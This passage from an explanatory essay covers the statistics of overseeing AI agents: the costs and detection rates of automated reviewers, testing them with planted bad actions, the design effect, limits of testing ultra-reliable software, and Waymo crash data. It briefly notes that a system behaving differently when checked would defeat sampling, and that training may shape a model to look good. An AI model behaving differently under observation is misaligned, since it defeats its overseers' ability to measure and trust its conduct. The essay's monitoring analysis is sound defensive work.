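An automated reviewer reduces k1 from dollars to cents, with the exact cost depending on the model and how much of the log it has to read. At an assumed 2 cents an action, reviewing the example organisation's million actions costs $20,000. If the reviewer catches 89 percent of bad actions, as Anthropic's auto mode classifier did with clearly dangerous commands, the break-even rate for a harm of $1,000 is about 22 in a million, compared with 20,000 in a million for a perfect expert.

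The cost of showing that a process needs no review doesn't depend on the price of a check, which cancels out of 3 × k2. Cheaper checks do make full review cheaper, so D falls and sampling saves less. If a perfect reviewer cost 2 cents a check, D for a $1,000 harm would be 20 instead of 20,000. An organisation that runs its automated reviewer on only a tenth of its agents' actions saves $18,000 a year but gives up nine-tenths of the protection.

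AI developers already run automated checks on a scale that people could not match. At $20 a transcript, it would have cost $9.6 billion for experts to read the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned in its September 2026 search for further incidents, and $184 million to read only the roughly 2 percent that Claude then reviewed. This was a single search done afterward, so it could not prevent anything in the transcripts it covered. Auto mode checks actions before they happen, but it skips file searches and edits inside a project, where k2 is small and even a cheap check may not be worth the delay.

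The automated reviewer itself is often the smallest part of the cost. If experts must review everything it flags, each false alarm costs $20. At the 8.5 percent false-alarm rate of auto mode's first stage, false alarms would add $1.70 to the cost of each action, 85 times the assumed 2-cent price of the automated check. With false alarms on 0.5 percent of actions, the check and the false alarms would together cost 12 cents per action. An organisation choosing between two automated reviewers should therefore compare their false-alarm rates before their prices.

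An automated pass can also change whether full expert review is worth its cost. Suppose that the agents take ten bad actions in a million and each would do $10 million of harm. Without automation, expert review of everything costs $20 million and prevents $100 million of harm. If an automated reviewer first stops 89 percent of the bad actions, 1.1 in a million remain, below the experts' break-even rate of two. Having experts read everything the automated reviewer approved would then cost $20 million to prevent $11 million of harm. But if the automated reviewer catches only half of the bad actions, five remain, and full expert review is still worth its cost.

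The answer depends on whether the automated reviewer catches more or less than 80 percent of bad actions, so its detection rate is what the organisation most needs to know. Checking randomly chosen approvals is a poor way to estimate that rate. If 1.1 bad actions in a million get through, an expert who checks 10,000 approvals, at a cost of $200,000, has about a 1 percent chance of seeing one. Testing the reviewer on planted bad actions reveals far more per hour. If it catches 299 of 299, the organisation can claim a detection rate above 99 percent on errors of that kind. Running those tests costs about $6, at 2 cents each. Most of the expense is the time experts spend devising 299 realistic bad actions and confirming that each is really bad.

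This is the economic reason for experts to spend less time checking agents and more time checking the automated reviewer. Sampling its approvals, as Clinton describes at Anthropic, works for common errors, because the sample will include some and the experts can find out why the reviewer missed them. To catch the $10 million failure, the experts would do better to write test cases and examine the actions the reviewer nearly blocked.

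## What a clean sample says about future work

Organisations mostly review finished work to decide whether to trust their agents with more of it. Judging last year's actions and predicting next year's require different evidence, even though the rule of three often gives nearly the same upper bound on the error rate for both.

The verdict on a finished batch is valid as long as the reviewer picks individual actions at random. The errors themselves don't have to be random or independent. They may be scattered over the year or may all come from one wrong setting in a single week.

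A claim about the process also covers future actions, which nobody can sample yet, so it needs two further assumptions. Future actions must be similar enough to past ones that the chance of an error stays the same, and errors must be close to independent, so that each clean check adds new evidence. If a system behaves differently when someone is checking it, the sample can't support the claim, because the checked actions are no guide to the rest.

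The two claims differ most when the reviewer reads everything. If experts who never miss an error review all million actions and find nothing wrong, the batch contains no bad actions. But the million actions are only a sample of what the process could produce, so the upper limit on its error rate is still about three in a million. If a failure costs $10 million, that limit allows an average loss of $30 million a year. A Bayesian who starts with the uniform prior would put the chance that the next million actions are free of errors at about one half.

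### Related actions count for less

Errors in the same session often share a cause, such as a misread instruction. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this, called the **design effect**. If a reviewer checks groups of m related actions, and the correlation between any two actions in a group is r, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)r

The design effect comes from the variance of a group's total score, where each action scores 1 if it is bad and 0 if it is acceptable. If the m scores in a group were independent and each had variance v, the total would have variance mv. A correlation of r between scores adds rv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, which makes the variance mv × (1 + (m − 1)r). The design effect is the factor 1 + (m − 1)r, and dividing the number of checks by it gives the number of independent checks that would estimate the error rate equally well.

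Suppose a reviewer reads whole sessions of 25 actions and the correlation within a session is 0.1. If the error rate is 1 percent, finding one bad action raises the chance that any other action in the session is bad from 1 percent to about 11 percent. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 300 actions in twelve clean sessions count as about 88 independent checks. They support an upper limit of 3.4 percent on the error rate instead of 1 percent. Certifying 1 percent takes about 41 clean sessions, or 1,025 actions.

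| Actions per group (m) | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 71% | 33% |
| 25 | 81% | 29% | 8% |
| 100 | 50% | 9% | 2% |

The percentages are the share of the nominal sample that remains. For a clean sample, they are slightly rough and usually too low. In the example, the loss is about as large as the formula implies only if each affected session contains three or four bad actions. Other patterns with the same correlation cause a smaller loss.

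Picking single actions at random from the whole year avoids most of the problem. If the million actions belong to 40,000 sessions, a sample of 299 will contain only about one pair from the same session. Checking whole sessions can still take less time. If the first action in a session takes ten minutes to judge and each of the others takes one, an average session of 25 actions takes 34 minutes and is worth about seven independent checks. That is less than five minutes per independent check, compared with ten for an action picked on its own.

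Spreading out the sample doesn't help when a cause affects everything at once. Suppose a faulty setting spoils 10 percent of the agents' actions in one month out of ten, on average, and the agents make no other errors. The long-run error rate is then 1 percent. A reviewer who reads all 83,000 actions from one month has a 90 percent chance of finding no errors, and that result will be correct for that month. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault, the reviewer needs data from at least 29 months, however many actions each month contains.

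### New versions and new uses

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) warns that any software update or change in the conditions of use may invalidate earlier experience. For an agent, an update can mean a new underlying model, a new tool or a rewritten prompt. If the example organisation changes models every three months, each version takes only 250,000 actions before it is replaced. Even if a perfect review of all of them found no errors, it could not show that the version's error rate was below about 12 in a million.

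Old evidence still has some value if most updates are harmless. Suppose the organisation has 30,000 clean checks of the old version, enough to put an upper limit of 0.01 percent on its error rate, and believes there is a 5 percent chance that the update introduced a fault affecting 1 action in 100. That possibility alone raises the expected error rate to at least 0.05 percent, five times the old limit. If 299 fresh checks all come back clean, the estimated chance of such a fault falls from 5 percent to about 0.3 percent, at a cost of $5,980. A short test after each update is therefore good value for detecting faults that affect many actions. It is almost worthless for detecting a new fault that affects 1 action in 100,000, because a sample of that size would miss it 99.7 percent of the time.

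A new use can change the error rate even if the agent stays the same. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures 94 percent accuracy, while one with the opposite mix measures 86 percent. With the mix of cats and dogs found in Germany, the accuracy would be 90.7 percent. Either tester could have found this figure by weighting their cat and dog results to match that mix, if they had known it.

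Suppose an agent makes errors in 0.1 percent of code edits and 2 percent of refund decisions. If refunds are 5 percent of its work, its overall error rate is about 0.2 percent. If its work shifts to an even mix of the two, the rate rises to 1.05 percent. Separate samples for each kind of work would have made the increase predictable, but they cannot show the error rate on a kind of work the agent has never done.

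Some changes in use are too small to notice. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) cite research in which slight changes to the form of harmful requests made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20 percent of the time. They propose that a regulator fix both an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to, so that a certificate covers only that range. This makes the claim more accurate, but someone still has to notice when the work moves outside that range.

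### Software that must almost never fail

According to Levy and Perl, a critical aircraft function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to demonstrate reliability of this order by running the software and counting failures (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). If a system has a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its average time to first failure is ten billion hours. That is 1.14 million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. By the rule of three, a failure-free test would have to run three times as long to establish this failure rate with 95 percent confidence.

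Butler and Finelli then asked whether repairs could shorten the test. Under a **reliability growth model**, testers fix each bug they find, plot the falling failure rate and extend the trend. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 repairs would make it reliable enough for flight control. But failures would become so rare that finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

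Systems that seldom act can be tested in less time. If a system makes one decision a month and a computer can test each decision in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls to 16 days. Butler and Finelli caution that testers also have to determine whether each answer is correct. The 16-day test includes about 14 million decisions, and experts would need 2.3 million hours to judge them at ten minutes each.

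How much redundancy lowers the error rate depends on whether the programs fail independently. If three separately written programs each fail on 1 input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, all three fail together on 1 in a billion. But if 1 percent of each program's failures come from a misunderstanding that all three programmers shared, the joint rate is about 1 in 100,000. Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment can establish independence at such low rates, since testers would have to measure the joint failures directly.

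Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian methods in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked how much a period of safe operation should raise confidence in a system. For a new airliner with a target of one accident in a billion hours, the flying done before certification added almost nothing to the engineers' existing confidence. Combining reliability growth models, analysis of the system's structure and good engineering practice raised the level of reliability that engineers could justify, but not to one accident in a billion hours.

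Safety standards partly reflect this argument. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but elsewhere states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Aviation instead relies heavily on controlling the development process. Levy and Perl write that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under the aviation standard DO-178. However, that record excludes software that correctly carries out a bad design. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by pushing the nose down, as its designers had specified.

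### Driverless cars

In 2016 the research institute RAND made the same kind of calculation for driverless cars. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites another RAND estimate, that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20 percent improvement on human drivers. It objects that the model behind this estimate, like similar models, uses a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few.

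Derek Jones, who took part in the 2025 mailing-list exchange, called the 400 years "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied that RAND was asking what a developer could show before anyone allowed that many cars onto the roads. Regulators face the same problem with airliners. Accident statistics show that most types turned out to be safe, but regulators have to decide beforehand whether a new type will be an exception.

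The mileage is now close to RAND's lowest figure. Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had in the same areas, a reduction of 95 percent. That implies about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. The formula for a sample with three errors gives an upper limit of about 0.029 per million miles, roughly a seventh of the human rate of 0.21. Even allowing for imperfect human data, this is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had on the same streets.

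The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of RAND's standard. Waymo doesn't publish deaths as a separate category and says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

Evidence for a single city can also be weak. Waymo has had no serious-injury crashes in three of its five cities, but the three records differ greatly in value:

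| City | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of none at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | under 0.01% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15% |

An average human driver would have a 15 percent chance of matching Waymo's record in Atlanta. People who expect Waymo to be safe there are relying mainly on its results in other cities.

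IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study from an institute funded by insurers, also found a large improvement, though a smaller one for crashes in general. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. Crash rates were 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies because those companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

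All these results combine many software releases. Waymo says that splitting the data by release would reduce its statistical power, and it evaluates each release separately before deployment. Its cars have recently driven about 17 million miles a month, a distance over which human drivers would have three or four serious crashes. If a release drove that far without one, that would be reasonable evidence that it was better than the average driver. Meeting the same standard for deaths would take about 16 months per release. The human figures exclude freeways, and none of the five cities gets much snow, so the results provide little evidence about driving on freeways or in snow.

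### How much earlier evidence shortens the test

When developers release a driverless car or an agent, they know how they designed it and how earlier versions behaved, as well as that it passed a test. Strigini considers it more realistic to ask how much safe operation adds to the confidence developers already had, but finds that the answer depends heavily on how strong that confidence was.

A simplified example shows how much the test can shrink. Suppose an error rate is either negligible or exactly at the limit p, and the developers have some confidence in the first possibility before testing. Each clean check makes the second possibility slightly less likely. The number needed to reach 95 percent confidence is:

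| Confidence before the test | Clean checks needed | If p is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1/p | 5.1 million |
| 50% | 2.9/p | 2.9 million |
| 80% | 1.6/p | 1.6 million |
| 90% | 0.75/p | 750,000 |
| 95% | none | none |

If earlier evidence already gives 90 percent confidence, the requirement is a quarter of the rule-of-three figure. For driverless cars, that would mean about 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. But a limit of one failure in a billion hours would still require 750 million hours without a failure, and a clean test of 10,000 hours would raise confidence only from 90 percent to 90.0001 percent. At that level, nearly all the assurance has to come from the earlier evidence, so anyone who doubts that evidence has almost no reason to accept the claim.

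When earlier versions are used as evidence about the next one, each version counts as one observation, however many actions it took. If 50 updates in a row introduced no serious fault, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6 percent on the chance that the next one will. This assumes that the next update is like the others, which is doubtful if the first 50 were small corrections and the next replaces the whole model.

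Evidence from design and simulation has similar gaps. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and put its own software in their place. In simulation, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids the mistakes that kill people now, but it doesn't show whether the software would make mistakes that human drivers don't, because the crash records contain no such mistakes. A simulation of an agent's past incidents would also miss any kind of mistake that was absent from those incidents.

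### Estimating failures too rare to sample

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, is trying to estimate failure rates without having to observe failures. Random sampling looks only at a model's outputs, but researchers can also inspect a neural network's internal calculations. Doing so might reveal that three conditions would together cause a failure, even if no test had combined them. Finding such a combination by trial can be impossible in practice, for example when an input has to match a cryptographic code.

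*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes ARC's experiments on language models with one to four layers, far smaller than any commercial model. The "failure" was a harmless one, in which the model's first choice for the next word was a particular word, such as "tree". The researchers chose words that came first less than once in 100,000 random inputs, and as rarely as once in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to about the computation needed to run the model 100,000 times, so ordinary sampling would usually find no failures. To learn the true rates, they ran the models a billion times.

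The best method that used the models' internals splits the final internal state from each run into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part. A thousand runs give a million combinations, some of which may produce a failure that none of the runs produced. The method assumes the two parts vary independently. It clearly outperformed ordinary sampling.

**Importance sampling** did better still. It searches for inputs that make the failure likely, draws them more often than normal, and then corrects for the extra draws. If it draws an input 1,000 times as often as normal, each failure on that input counts as a thousandth of a failure. Reviewers could similarly test an agent mostly on requests that seem likely to go wrong. They would need to know how common each kind of request is in real work, and their estimate would be too low if they overlooked a kind that causes failures.

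A third approach extrapolates from near misses. For certification, Levy and Perl recommend changing an input slightly many times, recording how strongly the model favours its best wrong answer each time, and fitting a normal curve to the results. The tail of the curve gives the chance of an error. On networks of 300 neurons, these estimates were within 1 percent of exact calculations. But when ARC fitted a normal curve to its language models, the curve described typical outputs well and rare ones badly. A certificate for one failure in a billion would depend almost entirely on the part of the curve with the least data.

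The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since turned to simpler networks, where it can prove results. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a method that calculates a network's average output from its weights, with less computation than sampling needs for the same accuracy. The method works on average over networks with random weights. Trained networks have structure that random ones lack, and ARC does not yet have a substantial example in which it fully understands how to find and use that structure. Hilton also says that a practical method would have to handle agents, which produce long sequences of outputs and may run programs along the way.

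Even a complete method would need to know what inputs the model will receive. ARC expects to learn this from ordinary samples, because training may have shaped a model to look good, but nothing has shaped the world's requests in that way. The estimate would therefore be wrong if next year's requests differed from those sampled.
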